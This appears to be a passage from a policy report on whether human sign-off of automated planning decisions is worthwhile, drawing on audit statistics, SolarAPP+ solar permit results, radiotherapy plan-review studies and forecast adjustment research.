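One obvious objection is that the council can't know p unless somebody looks at the plans. Factories have an advantage here, because Deming's rule, as described in SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, assumes that a defective part will make the finished product fail its final test. A wrongly approved extension faces no such test, so it may stand without anyone at the council knowing about the mistake.

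Opponents of universal sign-off argue that the council can audit a random sample of plans instead. The sample has to be random because auditors who pick files that look strange will learn little about the rest. It also has to include plans that nobody reviewed, since the council doesn't know their fault rate.

Suppose auditors examine 300 of these plans and find no faults. If 1 per cent of such plans were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The council can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the fault rate is below about 1 per cent. Statisticians use the rule of three for the general case, in which the upper limit on the fault rate after n cases without a fault is about 3 ÷ n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for samples of more than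 30.

In the invented example, the break-even point is 1.5 per cent, so finding no faults in a sample of 300 plans would be enough to justify leaving these plans unreviewed. Auditing the sample at £40 per plan would cost £12,000. A single fault would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent, which is above the break-even point, and the council would need to examine more plans before it could stop reviewing them.

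This assumes that the auditors notice every fault. If they catch only 60 per cent, as the ordinary reviewers do, a clean sample shows only that the faults they can detect affect fewer than 1 per cent of plans. The true rate could be as high as 1.7 per cent, above the break-even point. Auditors therefore need to work more carefully than reviewers with a queue to clear, perhaps by assessing each application before they look at the software's answer.

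Audits are much less useful when faults are rare but very serious. Suppose a fault in some other kind of plan costs £5 million and the rest of the example stays the same. Review would save money if more than about one plan in 67,000 were faulty. To show that the rate was lower than that, auditors would have to check about 200,000 plans and find no faults. That is nearly the number of small renovation applications England receives in a year.

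Similarly, Eypasch and colleagues warned surgeons that a series of operations without a complication doesn't prove it will never happen. Aircraft engineers face the same problem. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, mentions a requirement that flight-control software fail no more than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through use alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of software on which lives depend, because the testing would take far too long.

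An audit can also go out of date. Littlewood points out that test results predict later failures only if the test cases resemble those the software will handle in use, and that a program can be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. He also suggests that, where safety matters, engineers should treat a program as new after every repair, because the repair may have introduced another fault. A council that followed this advice would have to start counting again whenever the developer changed the AI model. It might also have to do so after adopting a new local plan, because applications that were once routine might now fall under different rules.

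A single council would find it hard to audit a sample of 300. That is more than 40 per cent of the small renovation applications an average council receives in a year, and the developer might update the software before the auditors finished. The 15 councils in the PlanAssist trial could share the work by auditing 20 applications each. But a fault that affected only farmhouses in Dorset might not appear in a sample drawn mostly from cities, and if auditors found no faults in 20 Dorset applications, they could conclude only that the fault rate there was below about 14 per cent. Dorset would need a larger sample of its own before it could safely stop reviewing routine applications.

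## Solar permits issued without a human plan reviewer

More than 200 American cities and counties no longer require staff to review the plans for many home solar installations. The installer enters the design in SolarAPP+, an online program that checks it against building, electrical and fire codes. If the design passes, the installer gets a permit at once. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a US government laboratory, led the program's development and has reviewed its results five times, once for a pilot and once for each year from 2021 to 2024. These reviews provide some evidence of what happened when local governments gave up sign-off.

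### How SolarAPP+ checks a design

Under the traditional process, an installer sends the building department electrical diagrams, calculations and a list of equipment. Staff check them and issue a permit, the installer does the work, and an inspector visits the house. The electricity company then gives permission to switch the system on. SolarAPP+ replaces only the staff's check of the plans.

Williams, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SolarAPP+ Pilot Analysis*, explain that the installer answers questions about the design, including the roof covering, the home's electrical panel, and the model of inverter (the device that converts the solar panels' current into the kind a house uses). The program then compares the answers with rules from the national model codes.

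*SolarAPP+ Performance Review* (Cook, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the designs connect to the house under what electricians call the 120 per cent rule. The rule limits how much current can flow into the busbar, the metal bar that distributes electricity inside the panel. In its usual form, the rating of the main breaker plus an allowance for the solar equipment may not exceed 120 per cent of the busbar's rating. If the breaker and the busbar are both rated at 200 amps, the limit is 240 amps, which leaves 40 for the solar equipment, so a design that needs 50 fails. It would pass this rule if the installer proposed a 175-amp main breaker, which would leave 65.

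If SolarAPP+ rejects a design, the installer can correct it and try again before paying the fees. Once the design passes and the installer pays, SolarAPP+ issues the permit directly in some places. More often, the installer uploads the approved plan to the local government's own permit software, which issues the permit instantly.

Staff still review the projects that SolarAPP+ can't handle. In September 2021 it accepted only new systems that weighed less than 4 pounds per square foot, on existing homes with no solar panels or batteries. It also set limits on the size of the electrical supply. The developers aimed to cover 80 to 90 per cent of home rooftop projects and left out complicated ones, such as systems with two types of solar panel.

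These limits also protected the program from some gaps in its specification. During the pilot, installers had projects with roof coverings that the developers hadn't considered. SolarAPP+ accepted only the coverings on its list, so those projects went to staff until the developers extended the list.

Once a design passes, SolarAPP+ turns the installer's answers into a checklist for the inspector. For example, the inspector checks that the inverter on the wall is the model the installer entered. The installer can use the same list to check the work before the inspector arrives.

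### The results from the pilot to 2024

The table below shows the main results. "Staff review" means the traditional process, and times are in business days from application to passed inspection.

| Period | Permits or projects through SolarAPP+ | Time: SolarAPP+ and staff review | Failed inspection: SolarAPP+ and staff review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2020–21 | just over 200 | 12 days shorter with SolarAPP+ | 19% and 12% |
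| 2021 | 3,291 | 32 and 45 days | 17% and 27% |
| 2022 | 11,092 | 38 and 51 days | 17% and 24% |
| 2023 | 18,906 | 33 and 47.5 days | 35% and 29% |
| 2024 | 37,393 | 12 days shorter with SolarAPP+ | no rate in the summary |

The pilot's failure rates are the share of inspections that failed, while the later rates are the share of projects that failed at least once. The 2022 times and both 2023 results exclude systems with batteries. The failure rates come from only seven places in 2021, twelve in 2022 and eleven in 2023.

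*SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* (2026), published under the laboratory's new name, the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), puts the time saving at 12 business days, the same as in the pilot. Long delays were also less common with SolarAPP+. In 2023, about 13 per cent of traditional permits took more than 30 business days to issue, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of SolarAPP+ permits (Cook, Akar and colleagues, *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)*, 2024).

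NREL's *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2022 Data)* (Cook, Yu and colleagues, 2023) puts the time saved in 2022 at 13 business days, but its abstract in the US Energy Department's research catalogue gives 8. The abstract probably preserves figures from a draft. It puts the staff time saved at between 3,500 and 13,900 hours, while the full review gives a range of 5,800 to 13,900. The gap between the two minimums is about what one would expect if the abstract's figure was based on 15 minutes for the quickest reviews, as in the previous year's review, and the full review's figure on 25.

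NREL's public announcement of the 2022 results, *Automated Permitting Speeds Solar Adoption Across United States*, also uses 13 days, so that is the better figure. The catalogue has a similar mismatch for the following year. Its entry for NREL's *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)* gives 7,200 hours of staff time saved, but the full review gives 15,400.

The savings in staff time are less certain than the savings in days because they depend on an assumption about how long a review takes. For 2023, Cook and colleagues counted 18,906 permits and 2,879 revisions, or 21,785 reviews that staff didn't have to do. Local governments had said a review took between 25 and 60 minutes. At the midpoint of 42.5 minutes, the total is about 15,400 hours, but it could be anywhere from 9,080 to 21,790. NLR's figure of 18,400 hours for 2024 is only about half an hour per permit, so the laboratory seems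 to have changed its method, and the two totals don't show a trend.

The five local governments in the pilot also spent 383 hours setting up the program and saved only 236 hours before the pilot ended. By December 2021, however, they had saved more than 2,700 hours. Most of the gain came from Tucson and the surrounding Pima County, which handle far more solar permits than a small city such as Pleasant Hill, California.

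### Were the two groups comparable?

In 2021, 17 per cent of projects failed inspection without human plan review and 27 per cent failed with it, but the gap may reflect differences in the projects and installers rather than the effect of review. SolarAPP+ turns away complicated designs, which then go to staff, and complicated systems are probably harder to install correctly. About half of the installers working in Tucson used the program, and they may have been better organised than the rest. Cook and colleagues warn that such differences could mislead readers about the time savings, and the later reviews repeat the warning and extend it to failure rates.

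The pilot allowed a fairer comparison because the same installers sent projects to both SolarAPP+ and staff, and every project was simple enough for the software. Williams and colleagues asked 16 installers to alternate eligible projects between the two until each of the five places had at least ten projects in each group. After that, the installers sent all their eligible projects through SolarAPP+. The pilot wasn't a randomised trial, since installers could still choose which project went where.

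In this comparison, SolarAPP+ projects failed 32 of 167 inspections (19 per cent), while the others failed 8 of 66 (12 per cent). These numbers are too small to show that plan review prevented failures. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Part of the gap also comes from Stockton, California, where both groups failed often and which made up a larger share of the SolarAPP+ inspections than of the others. Without Stockton, the rates are about 10 per cent for SolarAPP+ projects and 6 per cent for the others.

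The installers were also still learning to use the program. They revised 37 per cent of their SolarAPP+ applications, compared with 8 per cent of the others, partly because an "edit" button made some of them think they had to resubmit an approved design. The most common reason they failed an inspection was that the finished system didn't match the plan, often because they had fitted a different inverter.

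The fairer comparison therefore still showed a time saving, but no improvement in inspection results. The 2023 figures also give little evidence that the program reduces failures. About 35 per cent of SolarAPP+ projects failed at least one inspection that year, compared with 29 per cent of staff-reviewed projects. Cook and colleagues attribute most of the difference to Phoenix. Without it, the rates are 23 per cent for SolarAPP+ projects and 26 per cent for staff-reviewed ones.

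But a bad result is no reason to exclude Phoenix, which issued more SolarAPP+ permits than anywhere else. The good result in 2021 also depended heavily on one city, Tucson, which issued about half of that year's SolarAPP+ permits. Its SolarAPP+ projects failed inspection about 10 percentage points less often than its other projects. Comparing the two permit routes within each city reduces the influence of any single city. SolarAPP+ projects did better than the others in seven of twelve places in 2022, and as well or better in seven of eleven in 2023. These results suggest that dropping plan review didn't make inspection results much worse in most places, but they don't show that the program improves installations.

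Even the time saved may not all be due to the software. In 2023 the typical staff review took seven business days, but SolarAPP+ projects finished 14.5 days sooner. Revisions, which the seven days leave out, could explain some of the rest of the difference. So could scheduling, which installers told Williams and colleagues was easier when they knew when a permit would arrive. But SolarAPP+ projects would also finish sooner if they had quicker installers or simpler jobs. In 2022, systems with batteries took 64 days through SolarAPP+ and 55 through staff review, even though the program typically saved several days at the permit stage.

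NREL also had an interest in the result. The software's official record lists Jeffrey Cook, who led the research for the reviews, alongside Sunrun, a solar installation company (Dalecki, Cook and colleagues, 2025, *Final Technical Report*). NREL aimed to increase the program's use and paid $15,000 each to six local governments that adopted it. It handed the program to a non-profit foundation in December 2024 but planned to keep reviewing the results (Dalecki, Akar and colleagues, 2024, *SolarAPP+ Performance Review*). The researchers did publish the unfavourable failure rate for 2023, which makes their other figures easier to trust. Still, an outside team could settle the question fairly cheaply by assigning eligible projects at random, since the program already handles tens of thousands a year.

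### An inspector still sees the finished work

Local governments that use SolarAPP+ let installers start work without anyone approving the plan. But an inspector still has to pass the finished system before the owner can use it, so human approval now comes later.

In 2023, 78 per cent of the identified inspection failures on SolarAPP+ projects involved poor workmanship. A plan reviewer can't catch a fault such as a loose connection, because the system hasn't been installed yet, but an inspector can. The inspector can also find an inverter that differs from the one in the plan, which SolarAPP+ can't detect because it relies on what the installer enters.

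Most faults are also cheap to correct at this point. Cook and colleagues assume that fixing a failed installation and repeating the inspection takes eight hours of an installer's time, which costs about $200. Suppose a plan reviewer costs the council $50 an hour, an invented figure. Each 42.5-minute review would then cost about $35, so she would have to prevent a failed inspection on more than one project in six to cover that cost. She is unlikely to do that if most failures come from poor workmanship. The best argument for keeping her is that she might catch a dangerous design that the inspector would miss, and so prevent a house fire that would cost far more than $200.

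SolarAPP+ both approves the design and produces the inspector's checklist. If its developers have misunderstood a rule, it could approve an unsafe design and then produce a checklist for confirming that the installer built it. An inspector who knows the code might notice the mistake, but one who only follows the checklist might not. The inspection failure rate wouldn't reveal such a mistake. The rate can also rise for harmless reasons, since it includes visits when nobody was home, and a detailed checklist may lead inspectors to find more faults.

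SolarAPP+ permits have also shifted toward systems with batteries, from only about a quarter of permits in 2023 to almost three quarters in 2024. The 2023 comparison of failure rates for systems with batteries used just 156 SolarAPP+ inspections. Local governments are therefore using the program mostly for more complicated systems, for which there is much less evidence about safety.

Some supporters of automatic permits would also relax inspections. pv magazine's *New report finds adoption of solar permitting best practices eludes even the best states* describes a 2026 scorecard on which no state earned better than a B for its permit rules. The groups behind the scorecard want states to require instant permits and to allow remote or third-party inspections. A remote inspector may see only what the installer points a camera at, and an inspector whom the installer chooses and pays has a reason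 to be lenient. These changes might save money, but the results so far come from a system in which local inspectors check the finished work, so they are little evidence of how well automatic permits would work without those inspectors.

### Milton Keynes and the conditions for dropping prior approval

An English council planned to go nearly as far in 2018. RIBA's *Planning decision-making by AI on the horizon* (2018) reports that Milton Keynes hoped AI would handle householder applications under permitted development from early 2019, including the decision. Its chief planner, Brett Leahy, argued that there was no reason AI shouldn't assess these cases, because the assessments were purely technical. He wanted planners to spend more time on growth and on talking to residents. The announcement describes an ambition, so it can't show how well such a system would work, but comparing it with SolarAPP+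 helps explain when a council can safely drop prior approval.

The rules have to be complete and written down. SolarAPP+ works from detailed codes, but it still had problems where local rules differed from them. In the 2021 review, these differences were the most common obstacle for local governments that had delayed adopting it. Some also required zoning or planning reviews that the program didn't cover. Permitted development comes closer to having complete, written rules than most planning work does, but a few of its rules still call for judgement. RIBA reports that Southwark, a London borough, was considering rewriting its policies so that an algorithm could apply them.

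Someone also has to be able to check what the applicant enters. An inspector can read the model number on an inverter in a few seconds, but it is much harder to tell from a homeowner's drawing whether the back wall belongs to the original house. In its early trials, Milton Keynes found that AI was better at checking the paperwork for major developments, which arrives in standard formats, than for householder applications, which come from a wide range of people in many different formats. The council was planning to automate decisions on householder applications, even though the software had more trouble with those documents.

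Mistakes should be easy to correct, and someone should look for them before they become hard to correct. An electrician can replace the wrong inverter before anyone switches the system on. If a kitchen extends 6 metres instead of 3, the owners may have to demolish part of it, and the neighbour may already have lost her light. English planning departments also don't routinely inspect finished extensions. A building control inspector may visit, but he checks such things as the foundations and drainage, so a well-built extension could pass his inspection despite being 3 metres too long.

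An inspection after approval can make up for some weakness in the other conditions, but only if it happens early enough. For a kitchen extension, a council could let software approve the cases that meet every measurable limit, then send an officer to measure from the original wall once the builders have dug the foundations. If the software had used the wrong wall, the owners would lose a few days' digging instead of a finished kitchen. The visit would probably take longer than reading a draft report, so the council might save little staff time, but the owners would get their answer immediately and the officer would check the actual site.

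## Whether reviewers catch faulty plans

Sign-off protects people only if the person who signs notices when a plan is wrong. Planning offices have published little about how often their officers catch faulty plans. Radiotherapy departments have better figures because their staff check every treatment plan before use, and researchers have measured what the checks find.

### What a treatment plan is and who signs it

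A radiotherapy treatment plan sets where the machine aims, from which directions and for how long. A doctor or a program first outlines the tumour and the nearby organs on a CT scan. These outlines are called contours. The doctor prescribes a dose, measured in gray (Gy). Planners add a margin of a few millimetres around the target because organs move between sessions. A dosimetrist or a program then works out the beams.

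Two people usually approve a radiotherapy plan. The radiation oncologist, the doctor in charge of the treatment, judges whether it suits the patient, and a medical physicist checks it for errors, for example by comparing the planned dose with the prescription. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, explain that when a system redraws the plan at the start of a treatment session, clinicians must approve the contours, and both a physician and a physicist must approve the new plan. Radiotherapy plans therefore already get the human approval that supporters of universal sign-off want, usually from two people instead of one.

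### What the physicist's review finds

Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012), in *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, studied incidents that staff at two clinics had reported between 2007 and 2010. None of the 4,407 incidents harmed a patient, but 292 had the potential to be serious. For these, and for 30 minor ones, the researchers asked which of 15 common checks could have detected the problem. The physicist's plan review could have detected 63 per cent, and no other single check reached 50. A combination of checks could have detected 97 per cent. (The abstract gives the number of checks as seven but lists eight.)

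The 63 per cent is the share of errors that physicists could have found, though later papers sometimes quote it as the share they do find. Ford and colleagues already knew what had gone wrong when they asked whether a review would have revealed it, while someone reviewing a new plan doesn't know what, if anything, is wrong with it.

Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, collected 522 potentially serious near misses from three years of one institution's records and kept the 356 that began before the physicist's review. The review had found, or could have found, 180 of these. Of those 180 near misses, 125 went through the review, and the physicists caught 47 (38 per cent). The other 78 were found some other way. With a 38 per cent catch rate (d in the earlier formula), the invented council's gain of £15,100 from reviewing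 every plan would become a loss of £6,900.

The true rate could be lower than 38 per cent, because errors that nobody noticed were never reported. It could also be higher if physicists corrected some mistakes without reporting them.

Planting errors avoids this problem because the researchers know how many there are. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, put 17 errors into six mock patient charts and asked eight physicists to review them as usual. The physicists detected an error in 67 per cent of 113 chances. They noticed 92 per cent of the time when the planned dose differed from the prescription. None of them noticed when a chart used the wrong CT scan, although the published margin of error implies that only about six had the chance.

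A wrong dose is easier to catch than a wrong scan because a reviewer can find it by comparing two numbers. A plan built on the wrong scan may be internally consistent, so the reviewer has to think to check which scan it should have used.

### When a real patient will receive the plan

A physicist who knows that a chart is a mock-up may check it less carefully than a real one. *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, 2021), a Canadian study, compared machine-made and human-made plans for prostate cancer, first for 50 patients in a simulation and then for 50 whose treatment would follow the chosen plan. The study is still useful, though the software has since changed.

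UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), the hospital network's own account, reports that the program learned from the plans of 99 earlier patients and based each new plan on the most similar ones. The oncologists compared the machine's plan with a human's without knowing which was which. They chose the machine's plan 83 per cent of the time in the simulation, but 61 per cent of the time when the choice decided a patient's treatment. The share of machine plans they considered acceptable fell much less, from 92 to 86 per cent.

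The doctors didn't know who had made each plan, so open distrust of machines can't easily explain the drop, unless they had learned to recognise the program's style. The researchers, quoted in Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, attribute it mainly to a change in the doctors' perception and preference. In *Parallel/Opposed*, a published debate (Cardenas, Harms and Wang, 2026), Harms says that several other studies found a drop of a few percentage points when automated plans entered clinical use.

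These results suggest that people judge plans more strictly when a real patient will be treated with them, so tests with mock charts may underestimate reviewers. But choosing the better of two plans is easier than finding a fault in one. The Toronto doctors compared two plans, and nobody had planted a mistake in either. Their hospital went on to use machine-made plans for most of its prostate patients.

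More recent comparisons show that doctors approve nearly all automated plans but often disagree about how good they are. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, two oncologists accepted every automated plan but agreed in only 11 of 16 cases on whether the automated or manual plan was better. Cardenas, Harms's opponent in the debate, cites a study in which three physicians marked organs whose dose they wanted improved. For 83 per cent of the marked organs, only one of the three wanted a change.

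Even one doctor's approval can be hard to interpret. In *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, three doctors each reviewed an automated and a manual plan for 20 patients. They would have approved the automated plan in 58 of 60 reviews and the manual one in 55. But when they scored the same manual plans for quality, they rated 12 "unacceptable". So in at least seven reviews, a doctor would have approved a plan that he or she also rated "unacceptable".

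### Faults in plans that software made

The most direct test of sign-off on automated plans is *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, September 2026). It used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, a program for clinics in low- and middle-income countries that produces a plan after a user enters the prescription and margin and uploads a scan. The researchers made 20 prostate plans and deliberately entered wrong values for five. Some had a prescription of 66 Gy instead of 60, others had a uniform margin of 3 mm instead of the hospital's standard 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere, and one had both errors.

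Five physicists reviewed the plans. Four noticed the wrong prescription in the first batch of ten, and three did so in the second. The abstract's overall figure of 80 per cent is higher than these results allow. Two physicists never commented on the margins, so they missed all four wrong ones. The other three caught all four, but they cleared only 2, 5 and 10 of the 16 plans with the right margin.

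The plans looked good because the program had met its dose goals for the target it was given, which was too small. The goal was for at least 98 per cent of the prostate target to receive 57 Gy. The dose reaching 98 per cent of the target was typically 59.0 Gy when measured on the program's target, but 56.2 Gy on the correct, larger one.

To find the fault, a physicist had to measure a gap of a few millimetres in three dimensions. The researchers had written "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" into the target's name in half the plans, but the reviewers didn't seem to pay attention to these labels. All five reviewers worked at one hospital and didn't have the form on which the user had entered the margin. Reviewers who compared that form with the hospital's rule would probably do better.

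In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (2023), Nealon, Douglas and colleagues describe an earlier test of the same program in which they didn't warn reviewers that there might be errors. They deleted ten slices from the outline of a cervical cancer target, leaving gaps that anyone could see by scrolling through the scan. None of the physicists noticed in the final round of testing. In another part of the test, a radiation therapist pointed out every planted error aloud but then got distracted and approved all the scans, so a record of approvals would have shown no problems.

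Reviewers may also notice a fault and correct only part of it. Guberina and colleagues asked 13 physicians to correct outlines of the bladder target that two algorithms had drawn. The researchers picked places where the two outlines differed by more than 5 mm, and didn't tell the physicians which algorithm had drawn which outline. The physicians usually made bigger corrections to the worse outline, but it was still worse afterwards in 151 of 169 comparisons (89 per cent). This count doesn't measure how much worse it was, but it shows that the physicians' final outlines depended on the software's initial outlines.

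### Automation bias and rare faults

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of automation bias. People overlook a problem that the system failed to flag, or they act on its incorrect advice. A planning officer makes the first mistake if she doesn't notice that a draft omits a protected tree, and the second if she accepts the draft's incorrect statement that the tree is unprotected.

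Wrong advice can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among the very experienced.

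Staying alert should be harder when faults are rare. Norman Mackworth showed in the 1940s that people watching a dial for occasional signals began to miss more of them within about half an hour. Plan reviewers also have reason to relax because most of their suspicions turn out to be wrong. Of the three people who checked margins in Court's study, one physicist raised the fewest false alarms. If one plan in 100 had a wrong margin, a reviewer with that physicist's record would flag it along with about 37 sound ones. After a few weeks of this, many people would check less carefully.

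Most tests of plan review involve far more faults than reviewers see in ordinary work. For example, Nealon, Court and colleagues (*Development and validation of a checklist*, 2022) gave eight physicists ten automated plans each, half of them faulty.

| Test | How common the faults were | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gopan and colleagues, reported near misses | as in ordinary work | 47 of 125 (38%) |
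| Gopan and colleagues, mock charts | about three per chart | 67% |
| Nealon and colleagues, automated plans, no checklist | 5 plans in 10 | 27 of 40 (68%) |
| Court and colleagues, wrong margins | 4 plans in 20 | 12 of 20 (60%), with many false alarms |

Reviewers caught the smallest share of faults in ordinary work, as one would expect if rare faults are harder to notice. But the tests don't prove that rarity is the reason, because they differ in many other ways, including the kinds of error and how researchers learned of them.

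The best recent evidence on rarer errors is more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which doctors made lung pathology diagnoses with and without an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3 per cent. Only 12 of those 120 readings, or one in ten, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. But the doctors were making the diagnoses themselves, which probably kept them more alert than approving a finished document would. The trial also didn't vary how often the AI was wrong, so it can't show whether people become less careful when errors are rarer.

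In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, supervising cardiologists also spotted most of the AI's false statements. One described a heart feature that the scan report didn't mention, which a doctor could check by reading the report. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to the software more when its answer is harder to check. This fits the radiotherapy results, where reviewers were good at comparing doses and poor at judging margins. The same review warns that AI explanations don't reliably help and can make people trust a wrong answer more.

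### Ways to make review work better

Court and colleagues discussed ways to prevent the error with their participants and ranked default margins first, followed by an alert when a user changes one. They haven't tested either yet. The 2023 hazard tests provide a little evidence that better forms help. Trainee doctors at first caught six of eight planted errors in prescription requests. After the developers rearranged the form, five new trainees caught every planted error, but with so few people, the improvement could be luck.

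In a study by Nealon and colleagues, eight physicists caught 27 of 40 errors without a checklist and 35 of 40 with one. But they always used the checklist second, after practising on ten plans. The researchers then randomly assigned trainees to work with or without a checklist. Those without one caught 21 of 40 errors and those with one caught 21 of 30, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Checklists probably help, and most participants took less than half an hour per plan with or without one. The physicists complained about their 90-item checklist, so the trainees got one with 18 items.

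A second program can compare every plan with the records without the lapses that boredom causes in human reviewers. Gopan and colleagues estimated in 2016 that such software could detect 29 per cent of the errors in their hospital's records and 64 per cent of those in an international collection. Cleveland Clinic's *Automated screening reduces errors in radiation treatment planning* reports that errors fell by 24 per cent in the year after the clinic introduced its checker, and by another 59 per cent the year after. The most serious errors fell from 14 to 3 in the first year. These are before-and-after figures, so other changes at the clinic may explain part of the fall.

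An automatic check would suit the margin problem well. Court and colleagues expect different programs to agree on a margin to within about a millimetre, so a checker that allowed for this would still flag a 3 mm margin where the rule requires 6 mm. However, the checker would need the right rule, and someone would have to keep that rule up to date. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist* concludes that, after six years with an automatic checker, the department still needed a checklist and a standard plan document.

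Planting errors in plans is the best way to measure how many faults reviewers catch. Doing so regularly might also keep reviewers alert, since a reviewer who expects a test has a reason to keep looking, but none of the radiotherapy studies tested this. Nealon and colleagues planned to use planted errors as an entrance exam and give more training to anyone who missed one.

Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the system's answer is appealing because they can't anchor on an answer they haven't seen, but there is little direct evidence that it works. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared medical experts' own estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with the estimates they gave with AI support. In 560 assisted assessments, AI support led them to move their estimate across an important threshold 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. Making their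 own estimate first didn't fully protect them, and the experiment can't show whether it helped because no group saw the AI's answer first.

*Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues, 2026) describes 78 throat cancer patients at a hospital in Groningen whose treatment plans began with AI. For every fifth patient, a planner also made a complete plan by hand, and the team compared the two. The AI-based plans covered the tumour about as well and gave less radiation to the salivary glands. A manual plan takes one or two days, so the hospital couldn't do this for everyone. The comparison is valuable because the usual review approved all 78 plans, and approvals alone don't show whether reviewers would stop a bad plan.

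### What applies to building applications

An officer reviewing a PlanAssist draft will probably notice if it gives a different height from the drawing, since she can compare the two. She is more likely to miss a conservation area that the draft never mentions, or an old extension that makes the rear wall the wrong place to measure from. A checklist could include both. A separate program could compare the address with the council's constraint map, provided it didn't use the same faulty copy of the map as PlanAssist.

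The 15 councils in the trial could also plant errors. Each could put four faulty drafts into its officers' queues and remove them before anyone issued a decision. If officers caught 36 of the 60, the catch rate would be 60 per cent, give or take about 12 points. The published share of reports that officers left unchanged doesn't measure this rate. The councils could ask a random half of their officers to write down a provisional view of each application before opening the draft, and see whether those officers caught more of the faulty drafts than the others.

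The radiotherapy percentages don't carry over to planning applications. Physicists check different things, and a planning officer who visits the site has a source of information that doesn't depend on the software. But radiotherapy has more checks after the physicist's review, and the 78 near misses that physicists let through in Gopan's study were caught later. A householder application may get no further check once the officer has approved it.

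Testing reviewers with planted errors also requires a known right answer, such as a 6 mm margin in a hospital's treatment plan or the boundary of a council's conservation area. If two officers disagree about whether a 9-metre extension takes too much of a neighbour's light, neither has clearly missed a fault, so a council couldn't calculate a catch rate for such cases.

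## Whether planners' changes improve automated plans

A planner who can approve a plan can usually change it too. Supporters of sign-off see this as an advantage, because she can add information the software lacked. But she can also make a good plan worse, which is why the earlier cost formula counted such changes against her. In land-use planning it is hard to tell whether a change improved the plan, because many of the judgements have no known right answer.

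In supply-chain planning, software forecasts how many units of a product customers will buy, and a planner changes the forecast or leaves it alone. Sales figures come in within weeks, so planners can learn whether a change improved the forecast. Researchers have used these figures to check many thousands of changes.

### Forecast value added

The usual measure, which companies call forecast value added, is the error of the software's forecast minus the error that remains after the planner's change. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) give the example of a planner who raises a forecast from 600 units to 650. Sales turn out to be 580. The software was wrong by 20 units and the planner by 70, so the value added is −50.

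The first row of this table uses their numbers. The other rows, and all the reasons, are invented.

| Reason for the change | Software's forecast | Planner's forecast | Sales | Software's error | Planner's error | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales rose last month | 600 | 650 | 580 | 20 | 70 | −50 |
| The figure looked a bit low | 600 | 610 | 590 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| A price promotion | 600 | 900 | 850 | 250 | 50 | +200 |
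| A closed road outside the shop | 600 | 450 | 400 | 200 | 50 | +150 |
| A promotion that disappointed | 600 | 1,000 | 750 | 150 | 250 | −100 |
| **Average** | | | | **126** | **88** | **+38** |

Three of the planner's five changes made the forecast worse, but the other two corrected such large errors that her changes still cut the average error by almost a third. A company that counted only how many of her changes helped would underrate her.

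A change in the wrong direction always does harm. A change in the right direction helps as long as it is less than twice the size needed. In the last row, the software's figure was 150 units too low, so any increase below 300 would have helped, but the planner added 400.

### Changed forecasts in four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the best-known study of such changes, covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies. Three made medicines, food and household cleaning products, and the fourth was a retailer. The planners' changes made forecasts more accurate on average at three of the four companies.

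*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the paper, describes the procedure. At the start of each month, or each week at the retailer, the software produced a forecast for every product. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met, discussed factors such as promotions and the weather, and agreed a final figure. Planners changed more than 90 per cent of the forecasts at the food company but about 9 per cent at the retailer, probably because the retailer had four people to review over 26,000 forecasts each week.

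The error in the next table is the gap between forecast and sales as a percentage of sales, averaged over the forecasts that planners changed.

| | Changed forecasts | Software's error | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% |
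| Retailer, forecast raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% |

Planners made forecasts much more accurate when they lowered them, but less accurate when they raised them. More than a third of the manufacturers' increases moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism among planners and among sales and marketing colleagues who believe in their own promotions.

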